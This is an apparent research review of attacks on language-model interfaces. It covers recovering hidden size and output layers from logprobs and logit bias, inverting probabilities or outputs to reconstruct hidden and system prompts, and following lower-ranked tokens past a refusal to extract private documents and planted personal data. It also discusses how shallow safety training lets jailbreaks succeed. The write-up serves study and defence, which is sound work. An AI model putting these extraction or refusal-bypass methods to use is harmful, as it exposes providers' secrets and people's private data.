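The last column leaves out the cost of learning the geometry, which takes thousands of complete outputs. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta estimated this cost at about $500 with the top five logprobs and $16,000 with logit bias alone. The second figure is probably too low because it is based on eight requests per token, while bisecting from a range of 100 down to one millionth takes 27, which would bring the cost to more than $50,000. However, this is a one-time cost for each model, and whoever pays it can publish the result for everyone else to use.

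### What this means for the deep tail

The deep tail can be both useful and largely redundant. A list of 20 logprobs gives 19 equations. In a model with a hidden size of 4,096, the hidden state could still change in 4,077 directions without affecting the ratios between those 20 tokens' probabilities. The upper ranks contain too few tokens to supply the missing equations, but the deep tail has more than enough, and almost any varied selection from it is sufficient. Further scores mainly help to average out rounding errors.

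The number of independent scores users can obtain is therefore a better measure of exposure than the rank of the tokens scored. If a provider hides the scores of low-probability tokens but lets users raise any token into the visible results with logit bias, users can still recover most of the hidden information.

The redundancy doesn't extend to the most likely tokens. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output layer can produce accurate probabilities for the m most likely tokens, for fairly large m, and supports this with tests on random and trained layers. According to *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), two dimensions are enough to get both the single most likely token and its probability right.

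The toy model is less flexible because I chose its rows for easy arithmetic. Its token C can never rank first, because its logit is always a weighted average of the logits of A, B and E, with weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and so can't exceed the largest of them.

Such tokens are rare in large models. Because the top entries in a list of 20 logprobs can vary freely, a user generally can't calculate one from the others, so each can add new information. However, Basri and Jacobs describe what an output layer can express, and the top probabilities in actual text may still be closely correlated.

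### Measuring the model itself

The same geometry lets a user find the model's hidden size, D. In the toy model, any third output is a mixture of the first two, so a user who collects more outputs finds that they add nothing new and can conclude that D is 2. With a real model, rounding errors make every output look slightly new. Researchers therefore calculate singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along each independent direction. Ordered from largest to smallest, these values drop sharply after the first D.

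Carlini and colleagues used this method on five OpenAI models in early 2024, with the company's permission. They found hidden sizes of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five results but asked the researchers not to publish the GPT-3.5 Turbo sizes.

Working separately, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and saw the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would inflate the estimate. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time, based only on its resemblance to other models of that width.

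The collected outputs also reveal the output layer, except for an unknown change of coordinates. If G is any invertible D × D matrix, then

Wh = (WG)(G⁻¹h)

A model with output layer WG and hidden state G⁻¹h produces the same logits as one with output layer W and hidden state h, so an attacker can't tell from the logits which version the provider uses. Apart from this ambiguity, Carlini and colleagues recovered the output layers of ada and babbage almost perfectly, for $4 and $12. They estimated that recovering the layer of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo version would cost about $2,000 but didn't attempt it.

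A stolen output layer is a small part of a model. In Llama-2 7B, it holds about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of stealing it and no obvious way to reach the deeper layers. The main danger to hidden text is indirect. Knowing the layer's geometry makes every later distribution easier to rebuild, and attackers can use those distributions to recover prompts.

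Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta also saw benefits for customers. Each model's outputs lie in a distinct subspace, which works as a signature. If a provider's outputs change but stay in the same subspace, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes, the output layer is different. A customer could use this to detect an unannounced update, or a company secretly reselling someone else's open-weight model.

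OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs it returned, so users could no longer lift four tokens into the top five and read off their scores. Bisection still worked, because the bias still affected which token the model chose, but it cost more. Carlini and colleagues estimated that having both features made the attack about ten times cheaper. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta argued that the extra cost protects a model much less once someone knows its geometry. They wrote that removing logit bias altogether would stop these methods, but that customers also use it to block unwanted words and steer the text.

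### What rounding reveals

Computers round numbers, and the rounding can reveal the number format in which the model stores its logits. It can also reveal the overall level of the logits, which exact probabilities would hide.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, identifies the numerical format of a model's logits from a single request. A logprob equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that step. If the logits come from a coarse format such as BF16, which can represent only 65,536 different values, adding the right constant to every logprob gives values that the format can represent. The researchers try each constant that does this for the first logprob and discard those that fail for any of the others.

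The online article *precision extraction* gives the example of five logprobs, −1.0124, −2.3718, −2.8288, −3.7936 and −4.0593. Apart from rounding, adding 3.1374 to each gives 2.125, 0.765625, 0.30859375, −0.65625 and −0.921875, all of which BF16 can represent exactly. With 20 logprobs, an accidental match to a much coarser format is extremely unlikely, but the method confused two similar 8-bit formats in 11% of tests.

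GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appeared to use BF16 logits, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 appeared to use the finer 32-bit format FP32. The BF16 results are stronger evidence because the method defaults to FP32 whenever no coarser format fits, which could also happen if the provider adjusts the logits before calculating the probabilities. Zhang and colleagues consider the leak minor, and adding random noise to the logprobs prevents it.

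Chen and Gong recovered the overall level of the logits without seeing any logprobs. Their method relies on the spacing between neighbouring FP32 numbers, which doubles at every power of two. Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28, and the user adds 2 to the first and 4.0000014 to the second. The spacing at 32 is too coarse to represent the extra 0.0000014, so both sums come out as 32 and the tokens tie. If every logit were 0.125 lower, the probabilities would be the same, but both sums would fall just below 32, where the spacing is finer, and the second token's sum would be larger.

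By repeating such comparisons, Chen and Gong could recover two exact logits in at most 52 requests if the scores stayed stable and they knew the approximate range. Without a single known range, they needed about 118 requests on average in tests on three widely used programs for running models. The method succeeded on all 128 test inputs with each program.

They then recovered the complete output layer of a tiny model, with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64, using only its chosen tokens. This took about 1.4 million token choices, 98% of them for ordinary measurements of the gaps. The experiment shows that withholding logprobs doesn't by itself protect an output layer, although a commercial model would require far more token choices.

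Software can stop the rounding leak by subtracting the highest logit from all the others before it adds the user's bias, which removes the overall level. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference that had revealed the level and changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases. It doesn't hide the gaps between logits, so bisection still works.

### Rankings without probabilities

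A provider could also return the order of the tokens but withhold their probabilities. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) showed that the order alone carries information about the output layer.

Five tokens can be ranked in 120 orders, but the toy model can produce only 20 of them. As its hidden state turns through a full circle, each of the ten pairs of tokens swaps places twice, and each swap produces one new order. A real model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible orders, and a long ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for any other. In a test of 100 full rankings from Pythia 70M, a small open-weight model, one more training step made all 100 impossible for the model to produce.

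To steal the output layer, they used each token's rank as a rough substitute for its logit and calculated singular values as before. This revealed the hidden size and produced an approximate copy of the layer, which became more accurate as they added rankings. Their proof that the method works assumes hidden states follow a bell-shaped distribution and every token's logit varies by the same amount across contexts. In the models they checked, the logit assumption held well, but the hidden-state assumption held only roughly.

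The copy is too coarse to pass for the original, because almost none of the rankings it can produce are possible for the real layer. The researchers also proved that finding a layer to match a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. This is why they call the signature unforgeable, although a proof about the hardest cases doesn't guarantee that every case is hard.

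Limiting the length of the ranking prevents the theft. For Pythia 70M, the top 370 tokens were enough to rule out a sister model about half the time. The stolen copy became a better match than the sister model's layer only when the rankings included about 16,000 tokens. Between those lengths, a provider could prove which model it was running without revealing the layer. The researchers suggest a cautious limit equal to the hidden size, which is 512 for this model.

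A provider that lets users ban tokens may unintentionally reveal how the model ranks them. A user can ban the top token, see which one replaces it, ban that one too, and continue down the ranking. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens. That change would stop bisection but not repeated banning, so the length of the list matters. With a limit of 300 tokens, as in OpenAI's old logit-bias setting, a user would learn the order of the top 301, which is well below the hidden size of even the smallest OpenAI model that Carlini and colleagues measured.

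## Recovering hidden prompts from next-token probabilities

An attacker who has obtained a model's next-token probabilities, or rebuilt them from a restricted interface, can try to work back to the text that produced them. This is called language model inversion. In 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered 27% of short prompts word for word from a single list of probabilities. A 2025 method that combines the lists from many consecutive steps recovered 51%, and 60% in a collection of coding requests. Most of these prompts were only a few dozen words long, and the models were small and are now several years old. Recovery was much less successful for system prompts, which companies have more reason to hide.

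### Why inversion needs training

In principle, the probabilities from one step are enough to identify the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost never give the same final hidden state in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Exceptions require exact coincidences among the model's weights, which random initialisation and ordinary training avoid with probability one. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Coarse rounding could in theory give two prompts the same hidden state, but no such case appeared in billions of comparisons on six models.

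Even when only one prompt fits, finding it can be hard. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁷² prompts of 16 tokens, far too many to try. The search is much easier for someone who has the hidden state at every position in the prompt, because each state depends only on the tokens up to that point. They can try every possible first token, keep the one that reproduces the first state, and then do the same for the second. For 16 tokens, this takes at most 512,000 trials.

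Nikolaou and colleagues used this principle to build an algorithm that recovers the exact text. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a different search on the older GPT-2 model and recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token passages exactly. But the user of an interface sees only the scores that the model computes after the whole prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for that case to future work.

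Morris and colleagues avoided the search by having their inverter learn from examples. The attacker runs the target model on millions of known prompts and records the probabilities that follow each one. From these pairs, the inverter learns to estimate which prompt x is most likely given a list of probabilities v:

x* = argmaxₓ p(x | v)

A model trained to recover hidden prompts also learns what prompts usually look like. This helps it fill gaps, but can lead it to replace an unusual detail with a common one.

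### Reading one list of probabilities

The inverter is a version of T5, a model with 222 million parameters, in which an encoder reads one text and a decoder writes another. T5 represents each token it reads as a vector of 768 numbers. To match this size, Morris and colleagues split the logarithms of all 32,000 probabilities into 42 segments of 768 numbers, filling up the last one with zeros. A small network converts each segment into a vector. The encoder reads the 42 vectors in place of tokens, and the decoder then writes the prompt one token at a time.

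They trained it on about 2.3 million prompts of up to 64 tokens from public collections of instructions, and kept 1% of the prompts for testing. Exact match, the share of prompts recovered without error, was 26.6% for Llama 2 7B, a base model that continues text, and 23.4% for Llama 2 Chat, the version Meta trained to hold conversations and refuse some requests.

For comparison, a T5 model trained on text sampled from Llama 2 Chat, rather than on its probabilities, recovered no prompt exactly. Of about 20 wordings of a direct request to repeat the prompt, the best recovered 36.5% of prompts from the base model, more than the inverter did, but none recovered a prompt exactly from the chat model. The chat model's training therefore stopped it from copying out its prompt on request, but reduced the inverter's success only slightly.

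The inverter usually identified the topic and the sentence structure but often got names wrong. A question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship became one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program". In another case, it replaced John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* with J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and changed the publication date to match. Morris and colleagues tested this weakness by inserting details from real and invented biographies into prompts:

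| Detail in the prompt | Recovered correctly, base model |
|---|---|
| Country | 76–87% |
| Nationality | 34–65% |
| Month | 15–18% |
| Day | 9–14% |
| First name | 3–6% |
| Last name | 1.4% |

There are fewer than 200 countries, and the subject of the prompt often narrows down the options, while a surname could be almost anything. The training prompts also contained little personal information. In the medical example, an inverter's output might therefore show that the hidden prompt contains a patient's record but give the wrong name.

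The inverter's limits probably explain many of its errors. In smaller tests on GPT-2, increasing the inverter from 60 million to 738 million parameters raised the BLEU score from 38.5 to 47.8. Varying the target model's size from 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters made almost no difference. This suggests a bigger target isn't automatically safer, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

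### Using many steps

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* introduced PILS, short for "prompt inversion from logprob sequences", in 2025. A model produces a new list of probabilities at each step of its answer, and at 32,000 numbers per step, the lists soon become unmanageable. PILS therefore uses the softmax bottleneck to represent each full list with about D logprobs.

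At each step of a greedily decoded answer, PILS records the logprobs of D + 100 randomly chosen tokens relative to a reference token. For Llama 2 7B, this reduces 32,000 numbers to about 4,200. After 16 or 32 steps, a small network converts each compressed vector to the width that T5 expects. T5 then takes the vectors in order and generates the prompt.

The training data for 16 steps took up more than 500 gigabytes compressed and would have taken up about four terabytes uncompressed. Training an inverter took about a week on four GPUs.

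The compression appears to lose no useful information: with only one step, PILS recovered 27.0% of prompts from the base model, compared with 26.6% for the inverter that read the full list. The improvement comes from using more steps. The table gives exact-match rates for Llama 2 Chat on held-out prompts from the training collections and on two collections the inverter had not seen in training, which are coding requests and conversational prompts from the AI company Anthropic, many of the latter about harmful topics.

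| Method | Steps in training | Steps in testing | Held-out prompts | Coding requests | Anthropic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| PILS | 16 | 16 | 40.5% | 23.4% | 6.6% |
| PILS | 16 | 32 | 45.4% | 56.7% | 9.9% |
| PILS | 32 | 32 | 47.0% | 59.6% | 11.9% |
| PILS | 32 | 64 | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

An inverter trained on 16 steps improved when given 32 at test time, without further training. On coding requests, its exact match more than doubled. One likely reason is that T5 encodes the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, so it can handle longer inputs. The benefit levelled off as the number of steps grew, and an inverter trained on a single step gained nothing from additional ones.

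A high score on one collection of prompts may not carry over to another. Even the best version of PILS got at least one token wrong in 87% of the Anthropic prompts. Length may be part of the problem, because the earlier inverter's guesses for these prompts averaged 40 tokens, while the prompts themselves averaged 18.

### Why later steps help

Even if the first hidden state already identifies the prompt, later ones probably help by making the same information easier to read. Space isn't the problem, since a 64-token prompt contains at most about 960 bits of information and one hidden state of Llama 2 7B can hold at most 65,536 bits.

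The model computes each hidden state to choose one token. Details of the prompt that matter for that choice strongly affect the scores, while others may affect them only slightly. Suppose the hidden prompt asks for a Python script that averages the numbers in an array. The answer may begin with "Sure", which would suit almost any request. A few steps later, the model has to choose "average" over other things a script could calculate, so the prompt's request for an average now strongly affects the scores.

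Models also tend to repeat their prompts. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 Chat answers a coding request by describing the script it will write, in nearly the same words as the request. That description takes about 18 tokens, so an inverter given only 16 steps misses the end of it. This may be why going from 16 to 32 steps helped so much with coding requests.

To examine the role of repetition, the researchers added steps one at a time and recorded when the inverter could recover each prompt token with confidence. Much of the text needed only a few steps, but some tokens took longer. "Afraid" became recoverable when the answer reached the related word "fear", while "felt" became recoverable at "have", which has no obvious connection with it. Repetition therefore explains only some of the recoveries.

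With 16 steps in training and 32 in testing, PILS recovered 51.2% of held-out prompts from the base model and 45.4% from the chat model. Base models often repeat earlier text verbatim, while chat models paraphrase it, which helps explain the difference. Asking a base model directly for its prompt can work better than PILS. The best wording recovered 61.5% of coding requests and 64.5% of Anthropic prompts, compared with 48.1% and 35.4% for PILS. Inversion is most useful against models that refuse to repeat their prompts.

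Later hidden states also reflect the answer so far, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the scores and how much from the words of the answer. Separating the two would require training an otherwise identical inverter on the same answers without the scores.

### Newer models and other targets

The most recent model in the PILS experiments is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta released in 2024. The exact-match rate fell to 32.6% on held-out prompts, 21.6% on coding requests and 5.1% on the Anthropic prompts. The researchers suggest that more thorough safety and instruction training made this model harder to invert.

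The fall from 51% to 33% exaggerates the difference between the two chat models. The Llama 3.1 inverter learned from 16 steps rather than 32 and went through the training data 50 times rather than 100. With the same number of steps, the Llama 2 Chat figure is 45.4%, and the shorter training may account for part of the remaining gap. Two models are also too few to show whether newer models are generally harder to invert.

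An inverter works well only on the model it was trained for. Morris and colleagues trained one on Llama 2 7B Chat and tried it on the 70-billion-parameter version. Its token F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many tokens it gets right, fell from 76 to 43. A PILS inverter can also transfer between models with different vocabularies. It uses the tokens that both models share to find a hidden state of the original model that would give those tokens similar scores. Moving one from Llama 2 7B Chat to Mistral 7B Instruct, a model from another company, lowered its token F1 from 84 to 38.

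The attacker therefore needs millions of training examples from each target. They can generate these themselves for an open-weight model, but must pay for every logprob from a commercial one. So the attack is most practical against a service that adds a secret prompt to a public model and returns enough logprobs.

### System prompts

The researchers tested PILS on two collections of system prompts. One contains instructions that tell a chatbot to play a role, and the other contains instructions from real applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. They gave Llama 2 Chat each system prompt, asked it "Who are you?" and recorded 64 steps of the answer. They did not report exact match.

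| Prompts | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training collections | 79.4 | 88.9 |
| Role-playing instructions | 7.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT Store instructions | 10.8 | 34.1 |

A BLEU score of about 10 means the two texts share few phrases. The inverter may identify the application's purpose, but its wording is unreliable. The paper suggests that chat training makes models less likely to reveal their system prompts. But the inverter was also trained mainly on short instructions, and a model can answer "Who are you?" without using most of a long system prompt.

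Some evidence suggests that the training data matters a great deal. After additional training on just 50 examples from each collection, token F1 rose from 38 to 51 for the role-playing instructions and from 34 to 44 for the GPT Store. A large collection of realistic system prompts might therefore make the attack much stronger, and the researchers name this as a priority for future work. Prompt length could remain a serious obstacle, since Claude Opus 4's system prompt has 1,700 words, while prompts from the largest source in the training collection average 21.

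### What text alone reveals

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that an attacker with enough output text can recover much more of a hidden prompt without next-token probabilities than earlier work suggested. The text-trained inverter of 2023 had recovered no prompts exactly. The new method, output2prompt, collects 64 answers to the same hidden prompt, sampled at a high temperature so that they differ. T5's encoder processes each answer separately to save memory, and the decoder uses all of them to reconstruct the prompt.

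It recovered 21.1% of held-out prompts from Llama 2 Chat and 41.0% from the base model. Thus, 64 answers worked about as well as one complete list of probabilities for the chat model, and considerably better for the base model. Additional answers barely helped, as using 256 raised the BLEU score for the chat model only from 56.8 to 57.7.

PILS did much better than output2prompt on the chat model with a single answer, recovering 51.1% of held-out prompts against 21.1%, and 60.5% of coding requests against 16.9%. But these figures overstate the benefit of using probabilities, because PILS was trained on about two million prompts and output2prompt on 30,000.

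When training data is limited, prompts can be easier to recover from output text than from probabilities. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained several methods on 15,000 prompts from each of eight collections. On Llama 2 Chat, the method of Morris and colleagues, which uses one list of probabilities, recovered 0.05% of prompts exactly, while output2prompt, which uses text, recovered 4.0%. T5, the model trained as the inverter, is already pretrained on text but has to learn to interpret a list of probabilities from scratch.

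Ye and colleagues' method recovered 10.4%. It trains only an encoder, which converts an answer into vectors that the target model can take as input. The target model then generates the prompt. This requires the model's weights, so the method works only on open-weight models. For system prompts, the exact-match rate was 0.4%.

Text-based inverters also transfer better to other models, probably because different models give similar answers to the same question while their scores follow different patterns. On Mistral 7B Instruct, output2prompt reached a token F1 of 61, compared with 38 for PILS. An attacker with access to logprobs may therefore still prefer a text-based method if they lack the resources to train an inverter for their target.

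Other text-based methods aim for a prompt that works like the original rather than one with the same wording. Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, did this with no training and only five answers. They had GPT-3.5 propose prompts, ran each one, and revised those whose answers came closest to the originals. On a measure of similarity in meaning, this beat output2prompt by an average of 10.9% for answers from GPT-3.5. A prompt recovered this way may be enough to copy an application, but it can still lack private details from the original, such as a name, password or address.

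The newest of these methods trains a model to write backwards. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, generate text from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They reversed these texts and trained an inverter on them. The inverter starts from the end of an answer and predicts the preceding tokens until it has written the prompt. A short second stage of training used 400 real prompts. From a single answer, the inverter reached a BLEU score of 63.1, against 40.6 for the best version of output2prompt in the same test.

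The paper also reports an "exact match" of 64.8%, which isn't comparable with the PILS figures. A perfectly recovered prompt of this length has a BLEU score of 100, so the average BLEU can't be lower than the percentage of perfect prompts. The 64.8% therefore probably counts matching tokens rather than whole prompts. On answers from Llama 2 7B Chat, the same measure fell to 17%. With GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, the recovered prompts often had a similar meaning but much less often had identical wording.

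In contrast to the PILS results, Suhail and colleagues found the chat version of Qwen3-0.6B easier to invert than the base version (BLEU scores of 63.1 versus 40.6). A chat model's answer usually stays close to the question, while a base model's output may drift from it. Chat training can therefore make a prompt easier or harder to recover, depending on the model and the method.

All text-based methods depend on the prompt visibly affecting the answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that makes a model act as a historical analyst until the user types "CHANGE", and as a futuristic technologist afterwards. Unless someone types that word, the answers reveal only the historian role. Probabilities might reveal more, but the PILS tests on system prompts did not measure whether an inverter can recover instructions that have not yet taken effect.

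## Private documents and personal data beneath a refusal

Inverters often get names and other unusual details wrong, but these are easier to obtain when the model is close to copying out the hidden text. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues showed that an assistant's most probable answer can be a refusal even when a first token ranked a few places lower leads to text from a private document. By following such tokens, they extracted planted personal data from five models in more than half of their trials. The method did much worse on personal data from the models' training text, and some of its apparent successes there may be lucky guesses.

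### Why one early token matters

Because each token's probability depends on the answer so far, the probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ, given the context x, is a product:

p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

In the medical example, only the first factor is low. An attacker who can force "Maria" raises that factor from 0.02 to 1, which raises the probability of the record's first ten tokens from 0.017 to 0.83. The refusal would offer more protection if the later factors were low too. If the model were as likely to break off as to continue at each of the nine later steps, forcing "Maria" would produce all ten tokens only 0.2% of the time.

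Safety training often leaves the later factors high. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models. On harmful answers, safety training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens far more than those of later ones. Each chat model opened with a stock refusal phrase in about 96% of tests with harmful requests. Making the base model of Llama 2 start with such a phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Conversely, the chat models became much more likely to comply when given the opening of a compliant answer to continue.

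Qi and colleagues trace this weakness to the training examples, where refusals come at the start of the answer and hardly any answers begin to comply and then stop. Adding examples of that kind made refusals more robust. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes another remedy, which triggers a new refusal partway through an answer by reinserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Both studies concern harmful requests, but a refusal to copy a private record probably has the same weakness, since it also depends on the opening words.

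A single token can redirect a harmless answer too. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) substituted other probable tokens at each position in GPT-3.5's answers and let the model continue. In one answer to a trivia question, the correct name was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, after which the model almost always gave a wrong one. They found such turning points in many answers, sometimes at a punctuation mark. An assistant copying a document can therefore also change course partway through.

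### Finding a copy and following it

In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the assistant answers questions using two retrieved documents, which the software places in its hidden prompt. The attacker sends an ordinary question and asks the assistant to copy the hidden text. The question influences which documents the assistant retrieves, so the attacker can choose their subject. As a defence, the researchers also put examples of proper refusals in the prompt.

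The attack takes the k most probable first tokens and has the model continue each one for a few words. Some of these openings are refusals, some repeat the request, some answer the ordinary question, and some may begin a copy. A program ranks the openings by how much they look like the start of a copy, and the model completes the five highest-ranked.

The model often stops copying after a few sentences and turns to the ordinary question. The attacker therefore needs to detect where copying stops, explore the k most probable tokens again at that point, and pick the one most likely to resume the copy. The process ends when the answer ends or when no candidate looks promising. *Make Them Spill the Beans! Coercive Knowledge Extraction from (Production) LLMs* (2023) had earlier found that the same lower-ranked tokens contained harmful content that models refused to provide.

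The detector works because a model usually gives higher probability to text it copies than to text it composes. The next word of copied text is already in the model's context, so one token usually gets nearly all the probability, whereas in new text the probability is spread over several suitable words. A 20-token sentence has a logprob of −0.4 if the model gives each token a probability of 0.98, as in the medical example, and −13.9 if it gives each token a probability of 0.5.

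Real sentences are less uniform, so the researchers split each one into a fixed number of pieces and calculated the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the token scores in each piece. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 2,000 examples of copied and newly written sentences. Its accuracy ranged from 88% for Vicuna 13B to 94% for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

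These figures appear to come from tests with equal numbers of copied and new sentences, but copied sentences may be much rarer in real use. For Llama 3, the detector caught 95.7% of copied sentences and wrongly flagged about 8% of new ones. If one sentence in ten were copied, about 42% of the sentences it flagged would be false alarms.

A model can have equally high confidence in other predictable text, such as when it repeats the user's question or gives a stock refusal. This is one reason the attack also needs the ranking step.

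### Results on documents and planted data

The five models were GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Llama 3 8B Instruct, the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B, and Vicuna 13B, a chat model that academic researchers built on Llama 2. The documents came from six collections: BBC news, financial news, emails from the energy company Enron, summaries and texts of US bills, medical consultations, and programming tasks. The researchers took 120 documents from each collection and cut each document to about 200 words.

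To test for personal data, the researchers added made-up names, email addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers to the documents and asked for one person's details at a time. They compared their method with their best single prompt and with a set of rewordings of that prompt, using enough rewordings to match the resources their method required. The table shows how often each approach recovered a person's complete details.

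| Model | One prompt | Varied prompts | Lower-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 8.3% | 24.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.0% | 0.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 15.8% | 34.2% | 55.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 16.7% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 26.7% | 49.2% | 53.3% |

The models' results differ widely with varied prompts, but all fall between 53% and 58% when the attack uses lower-ranked tokens. Llama 3 had refused almost every request, yet it became as exposed as Vicuna, which had protected the data least. For these models, the refusal rate in visible text was a poor guide to what an attacker with more access could extract.

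The percentages are consistent with 120 trials per model. If that is the number, successes for Llama 3 rose from 1 to 64, far more than chance would explain, while the rise from 59 to 64 for Vicuna could be due to chance. Varied prompts recovered slightly more of Vicuna's email addresses than the new method did (81.7% against 80.8%).

Whole documents were harder to extract, because success required recovering every sentence. For two of the models, the researchers added a third comparison, an existing jailbreak method that steers the opening words of the answer.

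| Documents | GPT-3.5: varied prompts | GPT-3.5: jailbreak | GPT-3.5: lower ranks | Llama 3: varied prompts | Llama 3: jailbreak | Llama 3: lower ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 20.0% | 22.5% | 31.7% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 28.3% |
| US bills | 10.0% | 31.6% | 16.7% | 20.8% | 9.2% | 34.2% |
| Financial news | 14.2% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Enron emails | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.3% |
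| Medical consultations | 1.7% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.2% |
| Programming tasks | 5.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 42.5% |

The paper's method beats the jailbreak on every dataset with Llama 3, often by a large margin. But on US bills with GPT-3.5, the jailbreak extracted almost twice as many documents, and on programming tasks the two methods tied. These results contradict the paper's claim that its method beats the jailbreak on every dataset and model.

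Results for the other three models were mixed. The method extracted no complete documents from Llama 2 7B Chat in three of the six collections. On BBC news with Llama 2 13B Chat, it did slightly worse than varied prompts (4.2% against 5.8%).

Counting only complete documents can understate a leak, because exposing most of a private email may do as much harm as exposing all of it. The share of sentences from Enron emails that Llama 3 reproduced rose from 13% with varied prompts to 74%, although it reproduced only 13% of the emails in full.

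The researchers also varied k from 5 to 50 on Llama 3. Success increased with k, but more and more slowly. The commercial interfaces described earlier return at most 20 tokens, so a list of that length should give an attacker much of the benefit of a longer one.

### Containing a secret and identifying it

In the medical example, "Maria" is the only name among the top five tokens, so anyone who reads the list can pick it out. If the top five were instead equally plausible names, one of them correct, the attacker would have narrowed 1,000 names to five, gaining about 7.6 of the 10 bits. An attacker who can check guesses, for example on a login page, could then find the right name by trying all five. Without a way to check, a single guess would be wrong four times out of five.

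Documents are relatively easy to identify because a passage of several sentences is hard to produce by accident, and the detector gives further evidence that it is a copy. Even so, Zhou and colleagues mostly tested whether the response contained the document. They counted a document as extracted if all its sentences appeared somewhere in the response, even if the response also contained invented ones.

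The other measures suggest that extra text was common. On programming tasks with Llama 3, complete extractions rose from 6.7% with varied prompts to 42.5%, while BLEU, which penalises added text, fell from 35.8 to 23.7. It is also unclear whether a trial counted as a success if any of the five completed answers contained the document, or only if the attacker's final choice did.

The distinction matters more for training data, where the prompt contains no document to copy. The researchers asked models for the phone numbers of about 500 people from the Enron emails. This table shows the results when the request included the roughly 150 tokens that preceded the number in the original text.

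| Model | Greedy decoding | Lower-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 10.2% | 15.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.8% | 1.8% |

For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the improvement is about five people out of 500. When the request gave only a person's name, no model exceeded 2.8%. GPT-J did best, possibly because it had a smaller training set and so memorised more of each item.

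Zhou and colleagues argue that luck can't explain these results, because the last four digits of a US phone number are effectively random and a single guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. This argument assumes that the attacker makes only one guess. In a separate test on Llama 3, the researchers explored up to 500 candidates. If a trial succeeds whenever the right number is among 500 different candidates, an attacker who knew the first six digits and guessed the last four at random would succeed 5% of the time, which is more often than any Llama model did.

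The paper says that the attacker must select a final answer but doesn't explain how to recognise the right phone number. It also reports that success was still rising at 500 candidates. A longer list is more likely to include the right number, but it usually makes choosing it harder. The continued rise is therefore what one would expect if the researchers counted any list containing the right number as a success, though it doesn't prove that they did. Greedy decoding produces only one answer, so its results don't have this problem.

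### Memory or a good guess?

To test whether training data could be extracted, the researchers collected about 150 email addresses and phone numbers from websites created before 2022 and asked GPT-3.5 for them. When they gave the model only a person's name, their method raised the success rate for email addresses from 0% to 4.4%. When they also gave the person's domain, such as an employer's, the method raised it from 1.5% to 36.3%.

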